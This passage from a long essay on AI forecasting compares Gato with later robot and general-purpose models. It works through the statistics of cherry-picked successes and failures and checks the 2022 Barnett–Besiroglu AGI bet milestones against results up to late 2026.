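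In Scientific American's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Not as Imminent as You Might Think*, Marcus added that Gato worked well on all the tasks DeepMind reported, but rarely as well as other current systems. The Atari results and the hardest BabyAI level support his comparison with other systems, though Gato did match the specialist on the robot arm. His claim that Gato worked well on all the tasks is too generous, given its average of 26.3 on the Control Suite from images.

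Much of the disagreement was about what would happen as systems grew, which Gato's scores on tasks it had trained on couldn't settle. Testing transfer in models of several sizes, on many more new tasks, would have been more useful to both sides.

### Robot models after Gato

DeepMind kept Gato's basic design for its next system, RoboCat, but trained it on robot manipulation, without the games and conversation (Bousmalis, Vezzani and colleagues, *RoboCat*, 2023). A version with an even narrower training set, mostly stacking and building with blocks, learned from 500 demonstrations to put a blue block on a green one in 88% of attempts. Gato had reached 60% with the same demonstrations.

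This fits the idea that related training helps most, but RoboCat also processed images differently and received a picture of the finished task, so the training data may not explain the whole improvement. The systems performed almost equally on the standard stacking test with familiar shapes, where RoboCat succeeded 80% of the time, a specialist 79% and Gato 78%.

Transfer to an unfamiliar robot still required demonstrations. Without them, the limited version never lifted a gear with a new arm that had a three-fingered hand. The full version did so in 86% of attempts after 1,000 demonstrations. After the same number of demonstrations, it fit wooden shapes into a toddler's toy in only 13% of attempts.

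*Open X-Embodiment* (O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues, 2023) provided better evidence of transfer between robots. The researchers pooled more than a million recordings from 22 kinds of robot and trained models on data from nine robot arms. These models could do better than ones trained only on data from the setting being tested. One of the two designs started with a large model that had already learned from images and text on the web, and treated robot movements as another language. Later general-purpose models went further, using what they had learned elsewhere to work out how to move a robot.

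### What general-purpose models could do in 2026

*LIBERO-Agent* (Diao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general-purpose models on a simulated robot arm. The models received camera images, depth measurements and readings from the arm, which they could analyse with their own tools. They could send up to 50 small movement commands at a time and look at the result before continuing, but they had no ready-made commands such as "pick up the cup".

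The test had 30 tasks. On the short ones, a model got credit only if it succeeded in all three runs, so a model that succeeded 80% of the time would get credit for only about half of them. On the long tasks, a model got credit for the stages it completed in every run.

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Other five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the right object and do something simple with it | 100% | 80% | 0–60% |
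| Short and easy, such as pressing a button | 100% | 60% | 0–40% |
| Short and hard, such as inserting a tube | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Long and easy (stages completed) | 50% | 16.7% | 0–16.7% |
| Long and hard (stages completed) | 22% | 0% | 0% |

There were only five hard short tasks, so Astra's 40% is two tasks. The results still show a large gap between understanding a task and doing it. All seven models identified the right object in at least 90% of the tasks designed to test this, but one, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, didn't reliably complete any.

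Astra could also learn from a demonstration without further training, which Gato couldn't do in its early tests. A video of a successful run raised Astra's average on the long tasks from 36.0% to 66.2%. Adding a list of the robot's movements from another successful run lowered the average to 58.0%. Claude Opus 5 did slightly worse with the video than without it.

Manipulation looked weaker in a broader test, *Dual Exam* (2026), which compared ten general-purpose models on 1,088 items. On 51 items in game environments, Astra scored highest with 47.1 out of 100, and the next model scored 27.1. On 42 manipulation tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest with only 9.5, and Astra scored 7.1. If each task was graded pass or fail, those scores are four and three successes, so the difference between the two models means little.

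The two tests gave Astra different manipulation tasks, which may explain why its results look contradictory. *Dual Exam* included folding cloth and inserting a key. In some recorded examples, a separate controller moved the robot, so the general-purpose model may not have caused every failure.

By late 2026, one general-purpose model could write, interpret images, play games and control a robot arm, roughly the range that Gato's list suggested. It was still unreliable at difficult physical tasks. The scores can't show how much better it was than Gato overall, because these tests used different tasks and didn't measure performance against Gato's experts.

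Gato needed recordings of an expert for each task. Diao and colleagues instead gave the newer models instructions and tools, and Astra solved all the easy short tasks without any demonstrations. The models may have seen similar robot tasks in training, since the benchmark behind this test is widely used, but the testers didn't have to train them on each task.

De Freitas was right that memory would matter. Astra used an average of 1.38 million tokens per run on the robot tasks, while Gato could process only 1,024 at a time. But the newer models' success also depended on tools and repeated checking, which his thread didn't mention. They were also much slower. Gato controlled its real robot arm at nearly 20 actions a second, in runs of 20 seconds. Astra took an average of 11.5 minutes per run, in a simulation that paused while the model ran.

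## How much should a selected success move a forecast?

DeepMind counted the attempts in Gato's robot tests. For PaLM's jokes and DALL-E 2's gallery, readers in 2022 saw successes but had no count of the attempts. A selected success is still evidence, and forecasters can use basic probability to work out how much it should move a forecast. The answer depends heavily on what they were unsure about beforehand.

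### The best of k tries

Suppose a system has probability p of succeeding at a certain kind of task on each independent try. It fails all of k tries with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success, which would give the developer something to publish, is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a reliable system succeeds 90% of the time and an erratic one succeeds 20% of the time, a single run is 4.5 times as likely to succeed with the reliable system (0.9 divided by 0.2). This is the likelihood ratio of an unselected success. After seeing one such success, a forecaster who started at even odds should be 82% sure that the system is reliable.

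If the developer makes ten tries and publishes the best, the reliable system is almost certain to produce a success, but the erratic system also produces one 89% of the time. The likelihood ratio is only 1.12, so the forecaster should move from 50% to 53%.

The same selected success is much stronger evidence against the system being nearly useless. A system that works one time in a thousand has about a 1% chance of at least one success in ten tries, so the erratic system is about 90 times as likely to produce the published example. The table shows how both likelihood ratios change with the number of tries.

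| Tries behind the published success | Reliable (90%) against erratic (20%) | Erratic (20%) against almost never (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 200 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 163 |
| 10 | 1.12 | 90 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 10.5 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.6 |

A showcase can therefore show that a system sometimes succeeds, but it gives little evidence that the system succeeds reliably. When the success was picked from a thousand tries, it even does little to distinguish a system that sometimes succeeds from one that almost never does. DALL-E 2's users had made over 3 million images by mid-May 2022, so a picture that spread online because it was among the best of those was picked from far more than a thousand tries.

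Conwell and Ullman's test of DALL-E 2 found an average agreement of 22%, with 18 images per prompt. Putting those numbers into the formula gives about a 99% chance of at least one good image per prompt. That would mean OpenAI could have found a good image to show for almost any prompt in the test.

The 99% is too high, though. Agreement is the share of people's judgments that were positive, which isn't quite the share of pictures that were right. The tries also weren't independent, because some prompts were much easier than others. If DALL-E 2 succeeded 90% of the time on a fifth of the prompts and 5% of the time on the rest, the average would still be 22%, but only about 68% of the prompts would produce at least one good picture in 18 tries.

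### When nobody knows how many tries there were

PaLM's joke explanations show how much an unreported number of attempts can matter. If Google's researchers tried only six jokes and PaLM explained them all, a success rate below about 61% would be hard to believe, because a model with that rate would explain all six only 5% of the time. If they tried 20 jokes and published the only six successes, PaLM's observed success rate was 30%, and the equivalent lower limit is about 14%.

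Six good explanations out of six jokes are 729 times as probable from a model that explains 90% of jokes as from one that explains 30%. If a team instead tried 20 jokes to find six good explanations to print, it would be only 1.7 times as likely to succeed with the better model, because the weaker model has a 58% chance of explaining at least six.

Readers who don't know k, the number of tries, should average over its possible values. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that a developer tried once or picked the best of ten tries. The chance of a published success is then 95% for the reliable system and about 55% for the erratic one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.7.

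The success is also evidence about whether the developer picked the example. If the system is erratic, a single try would usually have failed, so a success raises the chance that the developer picked the example from 50% to 82%. Averaging the two ratios, which would give 2.8, is a mistake because it ignores this change.

Sometimes the number of attempts, k, isn't fixed because a person keeps trying until something works. Any system that can succeed at all will then eventually produce a success, so the example alone can't distinguish a system that succeeds often from one that succeeds rarely. Knowing how many attempts it took would help.

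When publishing poems by OpenAI's language models in 2020, Gwern reported how many poems had to be read to find one worth choosing. It took 50 to 100 with GPT-2 but, once the prompt was right, only about five and perhaps as few as three with GPT-3. The acceptance rate therefore rose from 1 or 2% to between 20 and 33%. This wasn't a controlled comparison, because it relied on one person's taste and Gwern had trained GPT-2 on poetry but only prompted GPT-3. The counts still made the poems much more useful for forecasting. Either model could produce a good poem if someone read enough of its output, and the poems alone wouldn't have shown how much less reading GPT-3 required.

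### Why the error rate matters for long tasks

Errors accumulate over many steps, so a small difference in per-step reliability greatly changes how often a system finishes a long job. A system with a 90% success rate per step finishes a ten-step job 35% of the time, while one with a 99% rate finishes it 90% of the time.

A success picked from ten tries is useless for telling a system that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 99% of the time, since both will almost certainly produce at least one. Even ten unselected successes in a row are only 2.6 times as probable from the 99% system, and 30 in a row are about 17 times as probable. Forecasters who care about long jobs therefore need many attempts, or direct tests of long jobs.

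The calculation somewhat underestimates systems that check their work. If a system that gets 90% of steps right notices and fixes half of its mistakes, its effective rate is 95% per step, and it finishes 60% of ten-step jobs. But mistakes that make later steps harder would lower that figure. Examples of single steps don't show how often either happens.

### From one system to a date for AGI

So far, the updates have only been about what a system can do. To update an AGI forecast, the forecaster also has to judge how much more probable that ability would be if AGI were near than if it were far off.

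Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AGI is near. She thinks a system announced this year has a 60% chance of being reliable at some task if AGI is near, and a 20% chance if it isn't. If the system isn't reliable, she expects it to be erratic. Learning that it is reliable would raise her probability of near AGI to 43%. One unselected success would raise it to 31%, but a success picked from ten tries would raise it to only 21%.

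A second forecaster might use the same percentages but have a different doubt. He thinks the system will succeed either 20% of the time or almost never. The same selected success should move him from 20% to 42%. Both forecasters are reasoning correctly, even though the first moves by one point and the second by 22. Such differences in doubt are probably part of why people reacted so differently to the same examples in April 2022.

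These numbers are invented, and the results depend heavily on the 60% and 20%. Someone who had followed earlier models closely might have expected the new ability that year whether or not AGI was near. If she had put the chances at 90% and 85% instead, even proof of the ability would have moved her forecast by less than a percentage point. Overlapping releases should get even less weight, for the reasons that applied to the cluster of announcements that spring.

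Forecasting a date also requires a rate of progress, which can't be determined from one system's level of performance. In a June 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander imagined a perfect benchmark of every reasoning problem, on which GPT-2 got 20% and GPT-3 got 40%. He asked why a later GPT shouldn't reach 100%. It might, but the first two scores are as consistent with later scores of 60%, 80% and 100% as with 50%, 55% and 57%. Alexander was close to 50-50 on whether this kind of scaling could produce the ability to model the world.

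In the same post, he forecast progress in language models separately from AGI. He gave a 97% chance that a significantly better language model would appear before 2030, and 66% that one would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning. But he gave only a 40% chance that AGI would arrive without any further paradigm shift beyond the bare minimum. A reader could accept the first two numbers and still disagree with the third.

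### What a developer's silence reveals

The calculations above treat the number of tries as unknown. But the developer usually has some idea of how many it made, and its choice not to publish the number might be informative.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981), an economics paper, analyses a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can report or conceal each one, but can't lie. If buyers can tell when he is concealing something, they assume that whatever he left out is bad, so his best strategy is to disclose everything.

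To see why, imagine that products have scores from 1 to 10 and that buyers assume a product is average if its salesman gives no score. The salesman with a 10 does better by proving it. Once he has, the average among the silent salesmen falls, so the one with a 9 does better by proving his score too. This continues down to the salesman with a 1, who gains nothing by disclosing his score. Milgrom's more general proof uses the fact that buyers with correct expectations can't overestimate quality on average. If a salesman never accepts a lower estimate than full disclosure would bring, he therefore can't get a higher one either.

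The result holds only if buyers can check the statement "I have reported everything I know", as Milgrom put it. Readers of an AI announcement usually can't check this. Milgrom suggested studying cases in which buyers can't verify how much data the salesman has, but left that for others.

He also analysed a version that resembles a gallery, in which the buyer has time to look at only a few pieces of data. The salesman shows the best ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those shown. This assumption limits how good the rest can be if the data are scores, but not if they are passes and fails, because everything shown is a pass and the rest could be too.

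Investors have a similar problem. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) opens with a firm that is selling shares and gives "an impressive demonstration of its new technology" alongside an audited financial statement. An auditor can punish a firm for leaving out a debt, but no one independently checked how many jokes Google's researchers tried.

Suppose developers of reliable systems publish their success rate half the time, and developers of erratic ones do so 10% of the time. A missing success rate is then 0.56 times as probable from a reliable system as from an erratic one. Multiplying this by the likelihood ratio of 1.12 for a success picked out of ten gives 0.62. A forecaster who started at a 50% probability that the system is reliable should fall to 38%, so an impressive example published without a success rate could make the system look less reliable than before.

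In 2022, it would have been too harsh to treat a missing attempt count as evidence of poor results. Many researchers didn't publish counts because hardly anyone expected them to, and some never kept any. A missing count suggests poor results only if a developer with good results would probably have published one. If readers start to expect counts, leaving them out will become stronger evidence.

### When picked examples are more informative

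Picked results can be better evidence than random ones, as long as the person judging them knows how many results they were picked from. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2018) found this in *Strategic Sample Selection*, which compares a person who sees random results with one who sees the same number of results picked as the best from a larger set. One of their examples is an exam in which students may choose their favourite questions.

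How much a selected success reveals depends on how results vary around a system's true quality. If they follow a normal distribution, the best of ten results is on average about 1.5 standard deviations too high. A judge who knows that there were ten can subtract this. The corrected result varies only about 0.6 times as much as a single random result, because the best of ten is rarely very far from its average. It is therefore a more precise measurement than a single random result.

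With exponential variation, which occasionally produces very high values, the best of ten results varies about a quarter more than a single result, so selection makes the evidence less informative. The Gumbel distribution falls in between, and selection makes no difference to how informative the result is. Di Tillio and colleagues called this case "a pure rat race", because a developer spends resources on extra tries but gains nothing when judges subtract exactly what those tries added. The developer still can't simply stop if judges will assume that it picked its best result anyway.

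This might apply to the visual quality of DALL-E 2's pictures, which comes in degrees. Nobody measured how much the quality varied, and OpenAI didn't say how many pictures it chose from. Di Tillio and colleagues found that uncertainty about the number of tries tends to hurt the judge, because she no longer knows how much to subtract for selection.

Whether a picture matches its caption is closer to pass or fail. The researchers' assumptions exclude that kind of result, but the earlier formula covers it. Suppose a developer has to report whether the best of ten tries succeeded. The erratic system passes this test 89% of the time and the nearly useless one 1% of the time. With a single try, the figures are 20% and 0.1%, so the tester would usually miss that the erratic system can do the task. Ten tries are therefore better than one for finding out whether an ability exists, but worse for telling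 the reliable system from the erratic one, because both usually pass.

That advantage disappears if the developer reports only successes. When all ten tries fail, the developer will usually publish a different example, and readers never learn that the first idea didn't work.

Selection can also help a judge who strongly leans towards rejecting everything, even if she doesn't realise that somebody picked the results. She will accept more often, which may correct more wrong rejections than it adds wrong acceptances. A forecaster who had dismissed large neural networks entirely might have made a better forecast by taking the galleries of 2022 at face value. But the improvement would have come from two errors partly cancelling out, which isn't reliable.

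### Failures can be picked too

Critics also choose what to publish, so the same formula applies to them. A system with success rate p fails at least once in k tries with probability 1 − p^k. If a system is right 90% of the time, a critic who tries it ten times has a 65% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it is right 99% of the time, a critic who tries it 300 times still has about a 95% chance.

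A single unselected failure is eight times as probable from the erratic system as from the reliable one. If the critic selects a failure from ten tries, the ratio falls to about 1.5, and with 30 tries it is barely above one. So a selected failure shows that a system isn't perfect, but gives little evidence of how often it fails.

Gary Marcus's examples of language model failures led to a useful test of this in June 2022. In January 2020, he had published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2 continued badly. For example, it completed "I grew up in Mykonos. I speak fluent" with "Creole". In August 2020, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published failures by GPT-3 in MIT Technology Review. In one, GPT-3 suggested sawing the door in half to get a dining table through a narrow doorway.

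In Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*, Alexander reported giving these old prompts to a newer version of GPT-3. It got between five and seven of the nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed right, depending on how strictly one judged. It also scored 4.5 out of six on the prompts that the earlier version of GPT-3 had failed, with half a point for an answer in which a lawyer goes to court in a bathing suit but recognises that this is unusual. To check whether OpenAI had trained the model on Marcus's examples, Alexander also tried a similar prompt for each of the GPT-2 failures, and found no sign that it had.

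Alexander saw a repeating cycle. A company shows an AI doing amazing things, and a critic, usually Marcus, finds simple tasks it can't do and argues that those tasks require real intelligence. A bigger model then does them, and the critic finds new ones. Alexander said Marcus might still be right about a hidden limit, but he thought critics had not identified it with any of their examples.

The GPT-2 half of the test is good evidence that those particular failures weren't permanent. The GPT-3 half is weaker, because Alexander tested only prompts that the older version had got wrong. Davis and Marcus (2022) pointed out in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* that such a test can detect improvement but never deterioration. They gave the newer version their whole set of about 80 prompts, including those that GPT-3 had got right in 2020, and the success rate rose only from 45% to 50%.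 For example, when asked how many frogs are on a log if six start there, two leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020, but the newer version answered five.

Marcus and Davis's original notes, *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, contain something close to a control experiment. They first tried their prompts on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on a version of GPT-3. They dropped every prompt that the game answered reasonably and didn't keep a record of them. All the remaining prompts had therefore failed once, and GPT-3 still succeeded in 71 of 157 tests. The game's version may have differed from the one they tested, but a failed prompt seems to have had about a 45% chance of succeeding on a second attempt without any progress in AI.

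If that is the right baseline, Alexander should have expected about three successes out of six even if nothing had improved, and he had about a one in four chance of getting at least four. His result doesn't show much improvement from one GPT-3 to the next, though it doesn't rule it out.

Marcus and Davis had run most prompts at two settings, and this also affected which failures the public saw. At the setting the article didn't quote, GPT-3 proposed taking the table apart, which they counted as a success. The article also quoted a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, in which GPT-3 digressed to the Cremation Association of North America. At the other setting, it sensibly said that the cigarette butt got stuck in the glass. So for at least two of the six prompts, the article quoted the worse of two answers. Marcus and Davis put both answers in an online supplement, disclosing more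 than most developers did about their successes.

The comparison between 45% and 50% also has problems. Davis and Marcus called their 2020 totals "essentially meaningless" because they had designed the prompts to be hard and included many near-duplicates. With so few tests, the difference has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points in either direction. The 2022 scoring was also strict. They failed an answer that reasonably suggested asking the waiter for a spoon for cold soup, but added that the diner might ask for a fork if there were no spoons. They did notice that the newer version gave fewer bizarre answers and made subtler mistakes, which pass/fail scoring doesn't capture.

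In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, Marcus accepted that models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But he saw "zero qualitative change", because the models still lacked an internal model of the world. He thought whether a later model could handle the exact prompts mattered less than whether similar failures remained easy to find. He said his tests were small because OpenAI had never given him and Davis proper access to GPT-3. They depended on other people to run about 150 examples, which could support only "a pretty good hunch".

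The distinction between particular prompts and general weaknesses is reasonable, but it makes the error rate more important. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find lots of failures within a day of getting GPT-4. Alexander declined because he also expected them to. Marcus added that they might find fewer "absolute howlers per attempt". That rate would have been a better thing to bet on, as with the bet he later offered on image models.

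Davis was more open about selection than most people on either side. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, he described the results as "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and said he had left out about ten correct answers to one kind of story, so readers can at least correct for the selection.

### Can a failure show that a model lacks an ability?

Gwern argued that sampling from a model can prove that it has some knowledge, but not that it lacks it. A picked failure may only mean that the prompt was bad. Gwern compared this to an IQ test, which is hard to ace by accident but easy to fail on purpose.

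In one example from Alexander's tests, the prompt described leaving keys in a pub and going home, then ended with "My keys are now". GPT-3 continued "in my purse", which is the wrong answer to a logic puzzle but a plausible way to continue a story. When Alexander asked directly where the keys were, GPT-3 gave the correct answer, that they were on the table in the bar.

The wording of a prompt could matter more than the version of the model. The LessWrong post *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning* had already reported that an earlier GPT-3 handled well all the prompts Marcus had shown GPT-2 failing. The prompts had been rewritten as questions to the physicist Stephen Hawking, who "answers your questions clearly and correctly". Alexander used the original wording on a newer version and got at most seven out of nine right.

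Decoding settings can also make a model look less capable than it is. A commenter on *Replicating the replication crisis with GPT-3* pointed out that with greedy decoding, which Google also used for PaLM's jokes, GPT-3 may return the same wrong answer every time, even if it would nearly always choose the right one after generating several varied answers and ranking them. Repeating the greedy test a hundred times would then provide no more evidence than running it once.

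Gwern's rule has limits. A model that guesses on a yes-or-no question has a 99.9% chance of being right at least once in ten rephrasings, so one right answer doesn't prove knowledge. A person who keeps rewording a question after seeing wrong answers can also supply the solution. Failures can't prove that an ability is absent, but counting them can help estimate the highest plausible success rate. If a model fails all of 100 independent tries, its success rate with those prompts and settings is probably below 3%. If it fails all of ten, the rate could still be as high as about 26%.

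It matters to a forecaster whether a system lacks an ability or has one that is hard to bring out, because better prompts or a little extra training might make a hidden ability easy to use within months. But someone using the system today will usually ask once, in ordinary words, so an ability that appears only after repeated rewording won't help them much.

Alexander also gave the questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% against GPT-3's 63% (these match 11 and 9.5 out of the 15 prompts he had tested). His point was that a child who makes similar mistakes isn't missing a special part of the brain for modelling the world. One child and 15 questions can't show that, but the comparison was also unfair to GPT-3, because Marcus had chosen the questions for GPT models' failures on them, with no similar selection against the child.

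### Underclaiming

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman 2021) warns about test sets made by having people write questions while a model answers them live, then keeping only the questions it gets wrong. That model scores 0% however good it is, as long as it makes some mistakes, and similar models will do badly too. Because people disagree about some answers, the same method could even produce a test on which a careful human scored 0%. Such tests can help researchers find weaknesses, but Bowman considered their absolute scores meaningless as a measure of ability.

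Samuel Bowman used "underclaiming" for statements that make the best current systems seem significantly less capable than they are. It often happens when researchers cite old failures as if they applied to new models. In 2017, Jia and Liang confused reading comprehension systems by adding misleading sentences to passages. The best system they tested fell from a score of 81 to 39 on the harder of their two tests. By 2019, a newer model scored 69 on that test, which halved the errors. Researchers still cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

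Part of the problem is that careful analysis takes time. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers analysing language models from a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five covered only BERT, a Google model from 2018. On a small test of common sense, BERT scored slightly worse than chance, while a newer model with a similar design scored 96%.

Published results can distort a timeline even if they are all correct, because the literature reports successes by the newest systems and failures by systems two or three years older. If a forecaster treats these systems as one generation, the failures will make the successes look less credible than they should, and she will miss how quickly the failures went away. She needs to record which model produced each result and how many tries it took.

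Bowman thought hype could do harm, and he understood why researchers worried about harmful AI might want to stress its weaknesses. But he thought this could backfire. A company that can see a system working will stop listening to researchers who insist that it doesn't, even when they are right about its dangers. He also worried that researchers who misjudged what current systems could do would be badly prepared for more capable ones.

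## Did the 2022 updates hold up against later measurement?

A forecaster who names the test, the pass mark and the deadline in advance can't choose the evidence afterwards. A few people made such forecasts around the time of the 2022 demonstrations, and the outcomes of many are now known.

In the best-known example, Barnett and Besiroglu offered in April 2022 to bet up to $1,000 against the claim in the fire alarm post, which its author had not yet retracted. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* listed seven milestones and offered even odds that AI developers would reach no more than one by 1 January 2026. For a deadline of 1 January 2030, Barnett and Besiroglu wanted odds of three to one in their favour.

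Two people accepted. Tomás B. took the 2026 version, with each side staking $500, and Nathan Helm-Burger took the 2030 version, risking $1,500 to win $500. Some readers complained that people with short timelines had little reason to bet, since money would be worthless to them if they were right about the danger.

Others noticed that the 2030 offer hardly contradicted the post. At three to one, it was a good bet for Matthew Barnett and Besiroglu if they thought there was more than a 25% chance that at most one milestone would be met. Barnett said at the time that he would probably lose the 2030 bet. The post had given dangerous AI only a little more than a 30% chance, so someone could agree with it and still decline that bet, and the main disagreement was about 2026.

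The rules were designed to limit cherry-picking. On the programming test, only a model's first answer to each problem counted, so generating many programs and submitting the best wouldn't help. The robot milestone was stricter, because videos that didn't report malfunction rates were "not admissible". When a reader mentioned a Boston Dynamics video from 2016, Barnett replied that it showed a robot putting one cup in a dishwasher and one can in the trash, and that it looked pre-programmed.

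### Why Barnett conceded

Barnett became less confident within three months. At the end of June 2022, Google's Minerva model scored 50% on MATH, a set of problems from high school mathematics contests on which the best published score had been about 7%. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning the 2026 bet to about 50%, and the 2030 bet to 25%.

He said he had lowered his chances mostly because MATH now seemed easy to him. Two days earlier, he had downloaded the problems and found that many needed only a standard method. Until then, he had relied on other people's descriptions and on "the cherry-picked problems I saw people blog about". Selected examples had therefore misled a sceptic too, by making a test look harder than it was. The earlier 7% record was also a poor guide to what models could do, because it came from a version of GPT-2 and the researchers who set it hadn't trained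 anything larger on the problems.

By November 2022 Barnett expected to lose the bet, and he conceded on 16 March 2023, two days after OpenAI released GPT-4. Tamay Besiroglu conceded on 23 December. Barnett's concession was also a forecast, because nobody had yet shown that AI had reached two milestones. He had also written that he didn't look forward to years of people declaring victory early.

He later called the bet "really bad in hindsight", even for someone with medium or long timelines. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, were already on course to pass 90% within a few years. The computing power used to train the largest models had been doubling every six months, a pace that would easily meet another milestone if it continued. The programming test, APPS, had a flaw that let incorrect programs pass. The 100,000 miles he had chosen for Tesla's driving software was less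 than most people drive in a lifetime. He still thought they had been right about only one milestone, the robot that could do the dishes.

### The seven milestones in December 2026

| Milestone | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every subject in MMLU | Average passed in March 2023, when GPT-4 scored 86.4%; harder to confirm for every subject |
| A training run that uses over 10^30 operations or would cost $1 billion at cloud prices | Probably reached on cost |
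| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | Reached before the 2026 deadline |
| Over 80% on the hardest APPS problems, counting only first answers | Probably within current models' ability, but developers now mostly report other tests |
| A gold medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Reached in July 2025 |
| A robot that reliably loads and unloads a dishwasher at close to human speed | Not shown |
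| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's driving software | Not shown |

The MATH and Olympiad results were enough to decide the 2026 bet, so Barnett and Besiroglu would have lost by July 2025 even on a strict reading. Some rows remain uncertain, mostly because leading developers rarely publish the cost of a training run and because a high MMLU average can hide a low score in one subject. If the answer key for a subject were wrong on more than a fifth of its questions, even a perfect model would fail that subject.

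Models have passed the tests they can take on a computer, but not the two that involve moving things in the physical world. Experts had been wrong in the same direction before. In *Language models surprised us*, Ajeya Cotra (2023) noted that progress since a 2016 survey of AI researchers had been slower than they expected in robotics and faster in language.

### Household robots

On 27 January 2026, 26 days after the first deadline, the company Figure released a video of a robot that comes close to the dishwasher milestone. Ngo (2026), in *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task*, reported that the robot walked to a dishwasher, put the clean dishes away in cabinets, reloaded the machine and started it. This took four minutes and 61 actions. According to Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, nobody intervened or reset anything, and one neural system controlled the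 robot's whole body using input directly from its sensors.

Figure's announcement doesn't give a success rate or the number of attempts filmed, so the video can't be used as evidence under the 2022 rules. The bet required an error rate below 1%, where an error meant anything with a reasonable chance of breaking a dish. To show this with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 300 consecutive runs without an error, and Figure published one run.

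A 1% limit is hard to meet over such a long job. If any failed action could break a dish, the robot could fail only about once in 6,000 actions. Figure says the robot can recover from its mistakes, which would make the limit easier to meet, but we can't tell from a single successful run how often it recovers.

Other companies have started testing robots in homes. *China's first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) described the SeeLight S1, which made breakfast in a model apartment in under eight minutes and loaded dishes into a dishwasher. The first 100 robots had gone to households for testing, and an expert said they still needed to become more efficient and better at understanding what people want. In October, *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* (Frandino, 2026) reported on a San Francisco company that was betting on humanoid robots for a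 cleaning service.

These are real advances over one cup in 2016. But on 3 December 2026, *Robots are finally folding towels* (DeGeurin, 2026) still presented folding a single towel as something robots were only just learning to do.

The milestone may also remain unresolved for reasons unrelated to ability. One of Barnett's readers doubted that anyone would bother to film enough dishwashing to establish an error rate. Companies have good reasons to measure a robot's failures before they sell it, but fewer reasons to publish the results.

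### Tesla's driving software

The driving milestone required Tesla itself to report the rate of major mistakes, including those that a human driver corrected in time, across the normal range of roads and weather.

Tesla's main safety figure measures its supervised software and the human driver together. Electrek reported in 2026 that Tesla claimed one major collision per 5.3 million miles with the software, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. The person behind the wheel prevents an unknown number of crashes. Tesla's *Article 39* makes a fairer comparison because its baseline is manually driven Teslas with active safety features. It reports a 40 to 69% lower rate of major collisions with the software, though also with a person supervising.

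Tesla's figures are disputed even as a measure of supervised driving. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman examined the report Tesla published in November 2025 and concluded that none of its headline claims about fewer collisions stood up to scrutiny.

A more relevant figure comes from Basenor's *Tesla FSD Crosses 14 Billion Miles*, a post on a vendor's blog, which reports that in August 2026 Tesla claimed more than 25,000 miles between driver interventions. That is a quarter of the distance in the bet, but drivers also intervene when nothing serious is wrong. If fewer than one intervention in four corrected a major mistake, the software would already meet the bet's standard, but Tesla's figure doesn't separate those interventions from the rest.

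Data volunteered by Tesla owners look much worse. The owners report "critical disengagements", in which the driver takes over for a serious reason. Electrek put the distance between these at about 400 miles for version 13 of the software. According to *Tesla's FSD safety metrics sharply deteriorating, says analyst*, the distance in cities peaked at 4,109 miles with version 14.1 in October 2025 and fell to 809 with version 14.2. In *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, Roth treated this as an apparent fall that needed explaining, which is sensible because the average can change when different owners report. The bet required about 24 times the peak distance.

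Tesla has also run taxis with nobody in the front seat since January 2026, so some crash data no longer depend on a supervising driver. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critic's analysis of official crash reports, counts 24 crashes in nearly 2 million driverless miles through September, or about one per 80,000 miles. Some may have been other drivers' fault, and remote operators were driving in a few, but the count also leaves out mistakes that didn't end in a crash.

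Tesla therefore didn't meet the milestone by the deadline, and nobody has shown that it has done so since. In 2022, one reader asked why the bet covered only Tesla, when a company such as Waymo might reach the milestone first. Choosing a different company could have changed the result, although the terms also required cars that could drive between arbitrary places in the United States.

Electrek also reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had told people to judge the software's progress by experiences users post on social media. Forecasters who did so would face the same problem they had with DALL-E 2's pictures.

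### What careful forecasters expected

A single bet could be unrepresentative, especially one that the people who made it later considered careless. Forecasting contests and surveys cover more predictions, and those about language and mathematics tests mostly show the same mistake.

In 2021, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest on the forecasting site Hypermind. The participants included superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. A year later, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered 169 superforecasters and experts, who could revise their forecasts until 31 October 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared their forecasts with what happened. In 2016 and again in the summer of 2022, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones.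 Alexander checked both sets of answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly*.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best MMLU score by June 2022 (Hypermind, 2021) | 57% | 68% |
| Best MATH score by June 2022 (Hypermind, 2021) | About 13% | 50% |
| MATH result (tournament, 2022) | Chance given to the actual outcome: superforecasters 9.3%, specialists 21.4% | Higher score than expected |
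| MMLU result (tournament, 2022) | Superforecasters 7.2%, specialists 25% | Higher score than expected |
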